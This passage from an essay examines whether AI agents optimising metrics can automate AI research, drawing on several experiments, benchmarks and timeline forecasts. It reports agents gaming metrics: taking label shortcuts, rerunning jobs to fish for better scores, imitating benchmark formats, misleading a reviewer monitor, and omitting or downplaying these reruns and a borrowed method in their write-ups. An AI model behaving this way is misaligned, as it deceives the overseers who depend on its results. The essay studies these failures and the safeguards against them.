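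But the 0.97 is probably somewhat too high. The agents could submit as many predictions as they liked, which Wen and colleagues admit made the test set more like a validation set. Some agents also tried many random seeds and kept the best. The comparison with human researchers is also uneven, since they were tuning known methods while the agents could invent new ones and had far more working hours.

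Wen and colleagues therefore took two of the agents' best methods to tasks for which the agents had not developed them. They could adjust the settings but not the methods themselves. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the experiment, gives the results:

| | Chat replies | Checking mathematics | Checking code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' best | 0.23 | – | About half of 0.47 |
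| Agents' best method | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Agents' second method | – | 0.75 | Below 0 |

The best method carried over well to mathematics and partly to code, so luck and overfitting can't explain most of its original score. The second method relied on the student's own initial judgements, which were much worse for code, and it left the student worse than its teacher on code.

In the last test, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the improvement was 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Anthropic's shorter account describes the tested method as the agents' most effective, but the technical report identifies it as the label-correcting method, whose PGR of 0.78 was well below the best. The researchers also tried only one simple way to get the student's initial judgements. So the result shows that a high score on small models doesn't guarantee an improvement at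 production scale, but it doesn't show that the agents' methods fail there.

The mathematics and code tasks also showed why new data isn't always enough to catch gaming. When agents worked on these tasks directly, they found ways to get the right labels without using the teacher or the student's abilities. Some of these shortcuts also worked on test data from a different source because it contained the same patterns. None of the researchers had predicted them. Anthropic disqualified the entries and concluded that people need to inspect the methods as well as the results.

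### Ten alignment failures

The August 2026 follow-up included many more checks from the start. Chen, Wen and Kirchner used agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, such as deception, flattering agreement with the user, and obedience to instructions hidden in a document. Five agents worked in parallel on each behaviour for up to 48 hours, and each method had about 30 minutes of training on one GPU.

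The agents had to improve on three to five benchmarks at once. The score was the geometric mean of the share of the gap to perfection that a method closed on each. A method that closes 80%, 80% and 0% has an ordinary average of 53% but a geometric mean of 0, so an agent can't succeed by neglecting a benchmark. The evaluator also rejected any method that clearly reduced the model's general abilities. Afterwards the researchers tested the methods in three further ways:

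- On a benchmark that the agents had never seen, the top method beat the untrained model for all ten behaviours.
- On models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, the selected methods still helped.
- In Petri, an automated audit that holds simulated conversations with the model, the selected methods reduced the bad behaviour in almost every case.

These results are much better evidence of lasting gains than the agents' own scores. The comparison with people is weaker evidence. The best agent methods beat the best of 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, but those researchers had up to eight hours per idea and could not revise it after seeing results. The agents' figure was the best of about 150 attempts, which makes it too high, according to the paper.

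Another experiment shows how much the additional benchmarks mattered. A team of agents working on resistance to hidden instructions with only one benchmark closed 70.9% of the gap on it. The team's method closed 2.0% of the gap on a related benchmark it had not used, and made the model worse on a second (−11.9%). Three more teams, each working on a single benchmark for resisting harmful requests, made large gains on their own benchmark, but the average change on the others was close to zero.

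Even with several benchmarks, the top-ranked method may be little better than one from the middle of the ranking. For two of the behaviours, the researchers ranked all acceptable methods and put four from different parts of the ranking through the Petri audit. The untrained model scored 7.5 for deception, where lower is better. A mid-ranked method reduced this to 5.4, and the top-ranked method to 5.7. For hidden instructions, the untrained model scored 8.7, the mid-ranked method 2.5 and the top-ranked method 2.1. The models may have been close to the best they could do, or the benchmarks may have provided no further useful signal. Luck in the top scores could also have contributed. Four methods per behaviour are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

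The follow-up also had more success with a production model. Claude Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training examples on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect audit score in about 60 hours. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full training, closed 72%. But the agent worked directly on the large model, so the result doesn't test whether methods carry over from small models. The audit was also the metric the agent was trying to improve. Anthropic says it has not tested whether such gains last through extensive further training on other tasks.

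### Twelve weeks at Amazon

Amazon has used autoresearch to improve the software behind its book recommendations. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes twelve weeks of work and more than 220 experiments on two systems.

The first system represents each book as a list of 128 numbers, so that books bought by the same customers are close together. Its metric, Recall@6, is how often a customer's next purchase is among the six nearest books. Engineers had spent four weeks reaching 3.79%. The agents reached 6.90% in experiments that took 9 to 19 hours each. One agent wrote the training code, another corrected it before each run, and a third suggested a new direction when progress stopped.

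Chandran and colleagues then tested the final model on purchases from 11 dates. The average was 6.18%, and the 6.90% was the highest of the 11. Measured against the engineers' 3.79%, about 77% of the gain remained, which fits a real improvement plus some luck. The comparison is imperfect because the engineers' version may also score differently on different dates.

The second system sorts books into groups and subgroups, and its main metric was how similar the books in each group are. The agent found it could raise this score by making the groups smaller, until many of the deepest ones contained a single book and were useless for browsing. The team limited the number of levels and added other measures, but none of the 15 runs met all three of the team's criteria. The engineers eventually decided to solve that part of the problem outside the model.

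The agent in the second system raised its score misleadingly without changing the evaluator, although the paper says that freezing the evaluator prevented agents from gaming the metric. The first system could have had the same problem, even though the paper says that having only one metric ruled it out. With only one metric, the team might not have noticed what the agent sacrificed to raise its score.

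The best example of an agent going beyond its metric came from the first system. Purchase records covered only about 17% of the books, and the engineers' version left out the rest. While working on something else, the agent noticed that these books were missing and added a way to place them by their text. Nobody had asked for this addition, and Recall@6 did not directly reward it.

The agents also wasted a lot of effort. In the first system, 18% of experiments failed for technical reasons. In the second, the agent tried one unsuccessful setting at least six times, despite instructions not to. The team still estimates that the agents saved about eight weeks of engineering work. All the reported gains were measured on past data, and trials with customers were still under way when the paper appeared. Recommendations that predict past purchases better don't always lead to more sales.

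### What the safeguards cost

The measures that worked in these studies differ greatly in price:

| Safeguard | Mainly protects against | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| New seeds for the finalists | Luck | Several more training runs for each finalist |
| A larger test set during the search | Luck and overfitting | 16 times as many evaluations to go from 16 questions to 256 |
| A small untouched test set | Inflated final scores | About a tenth of the search's evaluations, for 64 questions |
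| Regular checks on a second benchmark | Narrow gains | About 1.4% more time, for the full remedy that He and colleagues tested |
| Several benchmarks at once | Narrow gains and some gaming | Three to five evaluations per method, and the work of building them |
| An evaluator and test data outside the agent's reach | Tampering and leaked answers | A separate scoring service |
| Review of the code and logs | Gaming | A model's time for every method, and people's time for the important ones |
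| Tests on larger models and new tasks | Narrow gains | Training the method again, often at a much larger scale |

A larger test set can leave less time for searching. In one of the programs that Hu and Tang tested, a search using 16 questions greatly overstated its gain, but its real gain was about as large as that of a search using 256, because it could try many more ideas with the same resources. A team that only wants a good result can therefore search with a small test set, as long as it measures the result on a different one.

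Regular checks on a second benchmark can be useful even if the agent's way of proposing ideas stays the same. He and colleagues tried returning the version that did best on such checks. On benchmarks that played no part in the search, this raised the share of the gain that remained from 41% to 57%. Going back to an earlier version during the search whenever the two scores diverged too far raised it to 62%. The two methods reduced the gain on the agent's own metric by about 9% and 5%, respectively.

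Wen and colleagues found that limiting how often an agent can see its score suppressed gaming only when the limit was extremely strict, at around ten submissions in hundreds of hours. With more generous limits, the agents planned their submissions carefully and gamed the metric anyway.

In the August experiment, one monitoring model had to approve each method's code before training, and a second looked for cheating in the records afterwards. The second model found 39 cases in 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of them, the agent had rerun the same method in the hope of a better score. In others, it had imitated a benchmark's format in the training data or tried to mislead the reviewer. Only one case reached the top three, and it was a rerun. A monitor can miss cheating that an agent conceals well, so the true number may be higher. Chen, Wen and Kirchner point out that their agents were not trying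 very hard to avoid detection.

People remain the most expensive reviewers, but Wen and colleagues say they needed far less time to understand and verify the agents' methods than they would have needed to come up with them. They expect checking to become harder if developers reward agents only for results, because the agents may then produce methods that work but nobody can explain.

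## Whether a real improvement is a research contribution

An improvement can hold across new seeds, unseen data and larger models even if researchers in the field learn nothing from it. If an agent finds a better learning rate for one training script, the improvement is real but matters only to people who use that script.

A research contribution changes what a field knows or can do. A faster training method is a contribution, and so is a proof that a whole class of methods can't work, even though it makes nothing faster. A company that finds a better method and keeps it secret hasn't contributed, because the field still lacks the method. An agent that reinvents a published method without having seen it shows skill, but it doesn't contribute either, because the field already had the method.

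Six things largely determine how much a piece of work contributes:

| Part | What to ask | What a metric can register |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the gain | How much better is the result? | All of it, if the comparison is fair |
| Generality | Does it hold for other data, models and scales? | As much as the evaluator tests |
| Novelty | Did anyone know this already? | Indirect signs, if the baseline is the best known method |
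| Explanation | Do people understand why it works and when it won't? | Whether the explanation predicts new results |
| Usefulness to later work | Do other researchers build on it? | Nothing until they do |
| Choice of question | Was this worth finding out? | Nothing, because someone chose the metric first |

Good work can be weak on several of these criteria. A careful explanation of a known effect can be worthwhile even though it isn't novel in the usual sense, and a very large gain is valuable even before anyone can explain it.

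Gym designers have tried harder to capture novelty than any other part of a research contribution. *MLS-Bench* includes the best published method in the starter code for each of its 140 tasks, so an agent can't win by copying a known one. To stop agents from winning by tuning or brute force, it also locks the settings that all methods share, such as training length, and rejects models with too many parameters. When its designers removed the parameter limit, some agents beat the best human method just by submitting a larger model.

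An agent's opinion of its originality is weak evidence that its work is original. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) reports that Claude Code repeatedly treated cosine learning-rate schedules as a creative breakthrough, although they have been standard practice for years. Experts who read the *MLS-Bench* submissions found that agents mostly recombined the baselines they had seen and presented the result as new.

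High scores don't require novelty. In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 36 long tasks, such as developing models and speeding up GPU programs, with three attempts at each. Scores ran from 0 to 1, on a scale set by a deliberately weak starting program and an expert's solution. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, averaging 0.739. Li and colleagues then had language models assess the approach in each model's best solution to each task, and they judged only three of the 252 to be new. Many of the tasks call for good engineering rather than a new method, so the low count may reflect what it takes to score well more than what the models could invent.

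### Tuning and scaling laws

In the Stanford search described earlier, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 69.4% on the mathematics task, compared with the baseline's 48.0%, by tuning the settings around an existing option. That is a large gain, but it was measured with one small model, one dataset and one time limit. Unless the settings help elsewhere, the result is a minor contribution.

But tuning can contribute a great deal when it overturns a belief. In 2019, researchers at Facebook and the University of Washington retrained Google's language model BERT for longer and on more data, with only small changes to the method. The resulting model, RoBERTa, matched or beat the models published as improvements on BERT. This showed that BERT had been undertrained, and that some of the apparent progress since BERT might have come from extra training. An evaluator would have recorded the higher score, as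 it would for any other tuning, but not what the result showed about BERT and the models that followed it.

Scaling laws are a harder case for metrics because they beat no benchmark at all. A scaling law is a formula that predicts a language model's loss from its size and the amount of training data. A common form is

*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β,

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens, the word fragments that a model reads. *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited size and data. Researchers find the constants by training many models of different sizes and fitting the curve to their losses. Those models are deliberately ordinary. A gym that rewarded low loss would treat nearly all of the runs as failures, yet developers use such laws to decide how to divide a computing budget between a larger model and more data.

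A designer who already wants a scaling law can make it a task by asking the agent to predict the loss of a large training run and scoring the error. This is the best way to reward an explanation with a metric, since a good explanation should predict unseen results. But the designer can set this task only because someone first asked whether loss follows a law. The score would also depend on the range of scales tested. *MLS-Bench* notes that researchers have had to re-derive the laws for dividing a compute budget, and that a single scaling curve can stop fitting at new scales.

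### Gains that weren't there

A study can also contribute by showing that other people's gains were mostly illusory. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020), in *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, examined four years of papers on metric learning. This field trains networks to place similar items close together, for uses such as image search and face recognition. The papers often claimed to have more than doubled the accuracy of methods from a decade earlier.

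Musgrave and colleagues found that many of the comparisons were unfair:

- A widely cited paper from 2017 used a network called ResNet50, while its competitors used the older GoogleNet. In a search through bird photographs, ResNet50 ranked a correct match first 48.7% of the time before any metric learning, compared with 41.1% for GoogleNet.
- The code for a 2019 paper froze part of the network during training, which added about 2 points on the same photographs. The paper didn't mention it.
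- Most papers had no validation set. Their authors checked the test score at regular intervals during training and reported the best one.
- A common metric, Recall@1, gives a search full marks if the first result is right, even if the next nine are wrong.

Musgrave and colleagues ran a range of methods on the same network and tuned each one on separate validation data. Most performed about equally well, and the team concluded that the real improvements over the years had been "marginal at best".

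A gym would have given this study no reward, because its purpose was to make the comparison fair, and doing so lowered the apparent gains. But researchers learned from it which differences to ignore and gained a better way to test new methods, so it changed what the field knew more than many of the papers it examined did.

Agents can easily repeat the mistakes it describes, because a single score doesn't show which of several changes produced a gain.

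### Methods that need scale

Some methods look worse than the alternatives in small experiments and better in large ones. Suppose an old method's loss is 3.0 · *C*^−0.05 and a new one's is 3.1 · *C*^−0.06, where *C* is the amount of computation in multiples of what the gym allows:

| Computation | Old method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the gym's limit) | 3.00 | 3.10 |
| 27 | 2.54 | 2.54 |
| 1,000 | 2.12 | 2.05 |

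If a new method does worse at small scale but better at large scale, a keep-or-discard loop that tests only at small scale rejects it, and rerunning the experiment with more seeds only makes the rejection more certain. The vision transformer, which applies the architecture of language models to images, is a similar case. In the 2020 paper that introduced it, it did slightly worse than conventional networks of similar size when both were trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million images, but better when trained on about 300 million. Part of the paper's contribution was showing that the order reverses, which nobody could have found at the smaller scale.

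To limit this problem, *MLS-Bench* shrinks a task only if the known methods keep their published ranking at the smaller size. This check can catch a reversal between two known methods, but it can't show how a new method will behave when scaled up.

A researcher with a limited computing budget would usually train several small models, look at the trend and decide which ideas deserve a large run. Agents aren't yet good at this. On five pre-training tasks, *MLS-Bench* normally allows three full runs of a 345-million-parameter model. In one experiment, agents could instead divide the computation for the first two runs among up to 20 tests of models with 51 million to 345 million parameters. Four of the five agents got worse results than under the normal rules. Only GPT-5.4 improved, and it used little of the budget for these tests.

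### The argument that metrics are enough

Someone who expects gyms to automate AI research can accept all these cases and still hold that they matter little. The argument has three premises:

1. A valuable method sooner or later produces a gain that people can measure.
2. A research environment can measure that gain.
3. Search or training on that measurement will find the method.

If all three hold, nobody has to define novelty or importance, because agents that optimise the metric will produce whatever novelty is needed to raise it.

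Scaling laws and the metric-learning study are the obvious objections to the first premise, since neither produced a gain by itself. Other people may have since used the results to make gains, but a reward that arrives years later through someone else's work can't train an agent now.

A defender can reply that AI developers mainly want the gains. If a company spends $100 million on a training run, a change that cuts the cost by 10% saves $10 million, whether it is a new algorithm or a better setting for an old one. The company doesn't need the change to be publishable, and may prefer to keep it secret. An agent that finds such changes can therefore be useful even if a conference would reject its work.

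This reply is convincing about efficiency, but it supports a different conclusion, that metrics are enough to speed up AI development. That could be true even if agents contribute little to what the field knows. How much faster development would get depends on how long such gains last. Tuning an existing method eventually brings smaller and smaller improvements, and the next large one may need an idea that looks useless at first. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the work at leading AI companies depends on open-ended research and how much on raising well-specified scores.

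The compute needed for measurement is a problem for the second premise. OpenRSI, an open research community, is building tasks from real model-development projects. One run of its pre-training task, which covers models from 550 million to about 2.5 billion parameters, takes 18,432 H100 GPU-hours. The Stanford experiment compared 128 runs of its nanoGPT ideas per training update. Doing the same with OpenRSI's task would take 2.4 million GPU-hours per update, about 5,500 times as many as the Stanford update took. The models that companies sell are much larger than the ones in this task.

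Developers can test ideas on small models first and, as Karpathy suggested, move only the most promising ones up to larger models. Running one experiment for every task in *MLS-Bench* takes about 705 H100-hours, an average of about five per task. This screening works well for methods that help at every scale, and Karpathy's own tuned changes are a modest example. It fails for methods that do worse in the small runs, because they never reach the larger ones.

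*MLS-Bench* tested two strong methods, an evolutionary search and TTT-Discover, on tasks with three evaluation settings, one of them hidden from the agent. Scores held steady or rose on the visible settings but fell on the hidden one. Generating more ideas or running more rounds of experiments helped on the simpler tasks, but the gains soon levelled off. On a harder deep-learning task, no amount of either matched the best human method.

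Evidence from outside the benchmarks is also mixed. *Q* (2026), an August note that plots public records of discoveries over time, finds that discoveries of software vulnerabilities have accelerated sharply, but it finds no dramatic acceleration in discoveries of optimisations. The note covers only public discoveries, and AI companies have good reasons to keep better training methods secret.

The best reply is that the result depends on the model proposing the ideas, and models are improving quickly. In *FrontierCS 2*, Claude Opus 5.5 beat the original code of published papers in 58% of its runs. More varied evaluation settings should also make it harder for a search to overfit. So the premise may become true for stronger models even if it was false for the ones *MLS-Bench* tested. Withheld-method tests can help settle this because they use problems known to have a better method.

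### RE-Bench and MLRC-Bench

In METR's 2024 benchmark RE-Bench, human experts pulled ahead of agents when both had more time. The *AI R&D Evaluation Report* explains that this comparison is useful because agents that do much worse than experts under equal conditions probably can't automate the experts' work. But an agent that matches the experts on seven problems with fixed scores may still be unable to do the rest of their job.

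Since then, agents have beaten human experts on several tasks of this type. Kirgis and colleagues list the nanoGPT speedrun, Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment and an effort to improve the software of an automated research loop. RE-Bench is therefore no longer much reassurance that agents are too weak, but these successes don't show that agents can do research without a fixed metric.

MLRC-Bench, from 2025, moved closer to research because its seven competitions call for new methods. The best agent, built on an experimental version of Gemini, closed 9.3% of the gap between the baseline and the top human entry. Zhang and colleagues, who built the benchmark, also had a language model rate how innovative the solutions were, but its ratings did not match how well the solutions performed. An agent rewarded for high ratings from such a model might therefore learn to sound original without getting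 better results.

The models in that test are now far out of date. Newer benchmarks have taken over its role, including *AIRS-Bench* (2026), with 20 tasks from state-of-the-art papers, and *MLS-Bench*. In *MLS-Bench*, the worst known method scores 0 on each metric and the best scores 50. The best single human method in each task averages 42.6, because different methods win on different metrics:

| | First test | Final submission |
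|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.1 | 36.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.5 | 34.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 19.5 | 27.8 |
| Best human method | – | 42.6 |

The agents had the code of the human methods, so they could have come close to 42.6 by submitting the best one unchanged. But they were supposed to invent something, and they had only three tests to do it. In four of the 12 research areas, including robotics and optimisation, at least one agent's average was above the human one. The scale differs from MLRC-Bench's, so comparing the two sets of results doesn't show how fast agents have improved. It does suggest that beating a good human method has gone from very rare to fairly common in some areas.

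### ResearchGym

ResearchGym uses five papers that leading conferences singled out in 2025, with each paper's own method removed. To check that the tasks were solvable, Garikaparthi and colleagues put the missing methods back and came close to the published scores. In each run, the agent, built on GPT-5, had 12 hours, $10 of model use, one GPU, and a web search that blocked 160 pages related to the papers. It tried each task three times.

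| Task | Agent's average | Agent's best | Best baseline | Authors' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning new image classes without forgetting old ones (accuracy) | 30.8 | 80.4 | 86.8 | 88.0 |
| Processing materials-science text (F1) | 14.0 | 41.9 | 84.4 | 85.4 |
| Matching images with captions (recall) | 37.4 | 59.0 | 60.7 | 63.4 |
| Explaining predictions from time series (CPD, version A) | 0.329 | 0.589 | 0.448 | 0.463 |
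| Explaining predictions from time series (CPD, version Z) | 0.337 | 0.525 | 0.573 | 0.602 |
| Reinforcement learning with generated experience (return) | 580 | 1,407 | 3,395 | 4,102 |

Failed runs count as zero, which explains the low averages. Only one of the 15 runs beat the baseline on the main part of its task. That run, on a time series task, also beat the authors' own method. Garikaparthi and colleagues take it as a sign that agents can occasionally reach the state of the art.

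The success looks less clear when the two versions of the metric are separated. The reported 11.5% gain over the baseline is the average of a 31% gain on version A and an 8% decline on version Z. Compared with the authors, the agent scored 27% higher on version A and 13% lower on version Z. The agent may have found something useful, but a researcher would want to know why the results differ before calling it an advance.

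A further experiment tested whether the agent lacked ideas or the ability to carry them out. Garikaparthi and colleagues gave it a short description of the withheld method, without code or settings. The description raised the agent's score on the materials task from 49% to 83% of the original paper's result, but made little difference on image classes. On the reinforcement-learning task, the agent understood the idea and planned to generate artificial experience with a diffusion model, but its program never generated any. Its average return was 71, compared with 4,102 in the original paper. None of the runs with hints beat the baseline, so having a good idea was not enough for this agent.

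The agents' ideas were also repetitive. In more than 20 runs on the image-class task, they gave their methods different names, but every method combined a small trainable add-on to the network with a penalty for changing important weights. The instructions encouraged the agents to search the literature for other approaches, but they rarely did.

GPT-5 is more than a year old, and $10 is a very small research budget. But another $10 and 12 hours did not improve the results, and Claude Code with Opus 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2 were similarly unreliable.

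### InnovationEval

Epoch AI's InnovationEval, from October 2026, gave newer agents far more resources. Its first task, as Owen and Bye describe it, was to invent a way to train a language model further after its initial training. The evaluation compared the agents' methods with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recently published technique in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. The agents, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had never seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours, a strong baseline and no internet access, and had to do everything from the first idea to the final write-up.

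Sol improved on the baseline, apparently by adapting older methods it had access to. On a generous reading, it achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But its method slowed training, and part of the gain fell outside the rules of the task. Sol achieved only 15% of SDPO's gain when counting just the permitted part and comparing the methods after equal training time. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Anthropic had deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, according to Kirgis and colleagues, so the underlying model may be more capable than this result suggests.

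Both agents made their results look better than they were by rerunning almost identical training jobs until chance produced a higher score. Their records show they knew it would have this effect. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left its reruns out. Both agents also described their methods at length without saying how little the methods did or how much came from earlier work, so a reader who trusted the write-ups would have wrongly counted both methods as research contributions.

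By the time Owen and Bye finished, newer models had appeared whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. The task could no longer test invention, but it still showed whether a model could implement an idea it already knew. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model by using a partial version of SDPO, which its write-up never mentioned. Fable 5.1 tried SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments. In a separate trial, Owen and Bye gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these attempts matched the original result, which fits what happened with the hints in ResearchGym.

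One technique is a narrow basis for judging AI research in general, and Owen and Bye plan to add more. They say that recent models do far better than those of a year ago. The latest models have not been run on this test. In November, however, Epoch AI tested six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it sets for employees.

### What withheld-method tests miss

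A withheld-method test is better evidence of invention than a test with a weak baseline, because the agent has to beat methods that experts took seriously. But it scores the agent by the human paper's metric. In ResearchGym, an agent that investigated why the two versions of CPD disagree might have made a more lasting contribution than one that raised their average, but the metric would not have rewarded that work. It also would not reward an agent for showing that the published gain came from unfair tuning, as Musgrave and colleagues did for a whole field.

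The metric can also give an agent too much credit. An agent can beat a baseline by tuning it more carefully than the original researchers did, and the score would look the same as if it had discovered a new method. In two of the five ResearchGym tasks, the researchers improved on the baseline by only about one point, so careful tuning might be enough to match that gain.

The comparison favors people in some ways and agents in others. The researchers spent much longer on the problem than an agent's 12 hours, and the test includes only papers that succeeded, so it leaves out other researchers who tried the same problem and failed. But the agent starts with a question that someone has already found worth asking, good data, a suitable metric and the knowledge that a better method exists.

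In their shadow evaluations, Kirgis and colleagues had the original authors grade the agents' work instead of using a fixed metric. The authors rejected both papers but found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. The agents then tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets and dropped the most ambitious ones within ten hours. They never fundamentally changed direction afterwards, although they had days left and had spent less than half of their budget for model use. A second attempt at one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol, had many of the same faults.

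Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had done the work. Still, people who know a problem well can recognise a contribution that nobody specified in advance. One of the questions concerned language models' personas. Earlier work had shown that training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it behave badly in many other situations. The agent found that training on the style of such answers alone did not do this. The finding didn't answer the question it was given, but the authors thought it was potentially interesting. Scoring only the original paper's metric would not have counted this result.

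## What this means for forecasts of automated AI research

If practice on scored tasks is enough to make an agent a good researcher, AI companies can automate most of their research by building more tasks and paying for more training. Otherwise, agents may become very good at raising metrics while people still do much of the research.

Forecasters need to define success before they can put a date on automated research. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, uses a milestone called *Superhuman AI Researcher*. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than employ the world's best researchers without AI.

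### The case for short timelines

The argument for an early date has three premises:

1. Programs can score a large part of AI research.
2. Training on the scored part produces agents that do it at least as well as strong human researchers.
3. Either the agents' skill extends to the unscored part, or that part becomes too small to hold research back.

Much of building a model is engineering, and programs can check a good deal of it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* counts writing code, setting up infrastructure and overseeing training runs as engineering. AI has also improved quickly on some research tasks with checkable outcomes. On a benchmark where agents try to reproduce published results, the success rate rose from about 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later.

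More training on scored tasks has not always brought a leap in capability, though. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) says he had thought much more reinforcement learning might bring very fast progress that year, especially on programming tasks that are easy to verify. By August 2025 the extra training had happened, but he saw no large jumps. The length of tasks models could complete was doubling about every 135 days, compared with 210 days historically. Agents have become far more capable since then, so his report is mainly a reason not to expect every increase in training to bring large gains immediately.

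Premise 3 could come true in at least three ways. An agent that has run thousands of experiments may learn which kinds of ideas tend to work, which is knowledge that researchers use to choose questions. If experiments are easy to run, good judgement could also become less necessary, since a team that can test 1,000 ideas doesn't have to choose them as carefully as a team that can test only ten. And people can build evaluators for work that has none today.

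Some evidence suggests that agents are improving at work that programs can't score. In the Remote Labor Index, people judge whether an agent's work on a freelance project is at least as good as a paid professional's. The best agent's success rate rose from 2.5% when the benchmark came out to 15.8% with Claude Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. But the projects are in fields like architecture and video, the later agents also had better scaffolds, and nobody has shown that training on scored tasks caused the improvement.

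### The case for long timelines

The argument for a later date starts from the work that gyms leave out:

1. Programs can't reliably score the choice of a question, the design of a metric or the interpretation of a result.
2. Agents therefore improve at these things much more slowly than at scored work.
3. Research can't go much faster than people can do what the agents can't.

On this view, an agent could master every gym and still not reach the top level of MLGym's scale, which requires choosing its own research questions for years. As agents speed up the rest of the work, projects would spend a growing share of their time waiting for people to choose questions.

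*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August 2026 interactive agents at Anthropic worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Wilmers and colleagues call human attention the bottleneck for agent output, and hiring managers now put more weight on judgement and autonomy than on technical expertise.

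However, a bottleneck doesn't stop growth. The same study found that employees produced more as they adopted new AI tools, and some were building software to keep track of their agents. If that software gets good enough, people may not need to read most of the output.

### A bottleneck calculation

Suppose a research project takes 100 days. Agents make 70 days' worth of the work ten times faster, and the other 30 days' worth takes as long as before. The project now takes 7 + 30 = 37 days, so research goes about 2.7 times as fast. In general, if a share *p* of the work becomes *k* times faster,

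overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*).

Computer scientists know this formula as Amdahl's law. The result depends heavily on the share:

| Share of work that speeds up | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 70% | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

If scored work takes up 70 days of a 100-day project, agents that did all of it instantly could make research only 3.3 times as fast. If they do it ten times as fast, the project takes 37 days, and unscored work fills 30 of them, or 81%. Halving the time that the unscored work takes would then shorten the project to 22 days and make research 4.5 times as fast, a bigger gain than making the scored work another ten times faster.

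These numbers are only illustrative. Nobody has measured the share, and it isn't clear how to, because an afternoon of debugging can mix routine work with judgement. The formula assumes that people freed from scored work can switch to the rest, which may be hard for a specialist. It also assumes that every project needs a fixed amount of judgement. The true speed-up is larger if extra experiments can replace some of that judgement, and smaller if agents produce many doubtful results that people have to check. Writing code faster also doesn't shorten a training run that needs two weeks on a cluster.

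Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, applies similar reasoning to code at Anthropic. If the work other than coding is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can raise code output only up to a limit. If half of the work was originally not coding, code output can at most double. A company whose code output rises by much more than that must have loosened the bottleneck or be writing a lot of less important code.

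People who use this kind of arithmetic disagree widely about the inputs. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would require AI to raise its employees' productivity roughly ten times as much as it had so far. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes this to mean speeding up people's work about 40-fold. It is very sceptical of that figure and guesses that about 5-fold would be enough. In the formula above, a 5-fold speed-up doubles progress if the share is 62.5%, and a 40-fold one does if the share is 51%. A small disagreement about the share can therefore lead to a very large one about how capable agents need to be.

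### What Anthropic has measured

Anthropic's researchers have made claims that support both arguments. Wen and colleagues concluded from their weak-to-strong experiment that automated research is "already practical" on problems whose outcomes a program can grade. But they note that most of today's alignment research can't be graded this way. They expect the main bottleneck to move from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations on which agents can improve their scores without overfitting.

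They also hope to remove that bottleneck. A general solution to the weak-to-strong problem would let a capable model learn from flawed supervision, such as people's opinions about which research questions are worth asking. Developers might then be able to train agents on work that no program can grade.

In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude had been leading 26% of its AI research and development in August, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the degree of automation on a scale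 developed by Epoch AI.

None of the work reached the highest level on this scale, where AI works with no human involvement. At the level below, AI does most of a task from general instructions while people supervise. More than 90% of the work was at least collaborative, meaning Claude worked on it together with people.

The share of work led by Claude rose from less than 1% in February to 26% six months later. That is a remarkable rise, but a threshold can make steady progress look sudden, because many tasks may have been just short of it. The figure also can't be converted into a speed-up. If Claude did 26% of the work in no time and everything else stayed the same, research would go 1.35 times as fast, but Claude also speeds up the tasks it doesn't lead. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic gives the numbers a more modest purpose,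 which is to let the public follow how far AI is building its own successors. It plans to give outside evaluators access to the underlying data.

One outside evaluator has already looked at the speed of progress itself. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, summarises what it found:

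- Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before.
- Faster growth in training compute did not explain the change.
- AI assistance accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.
- No obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

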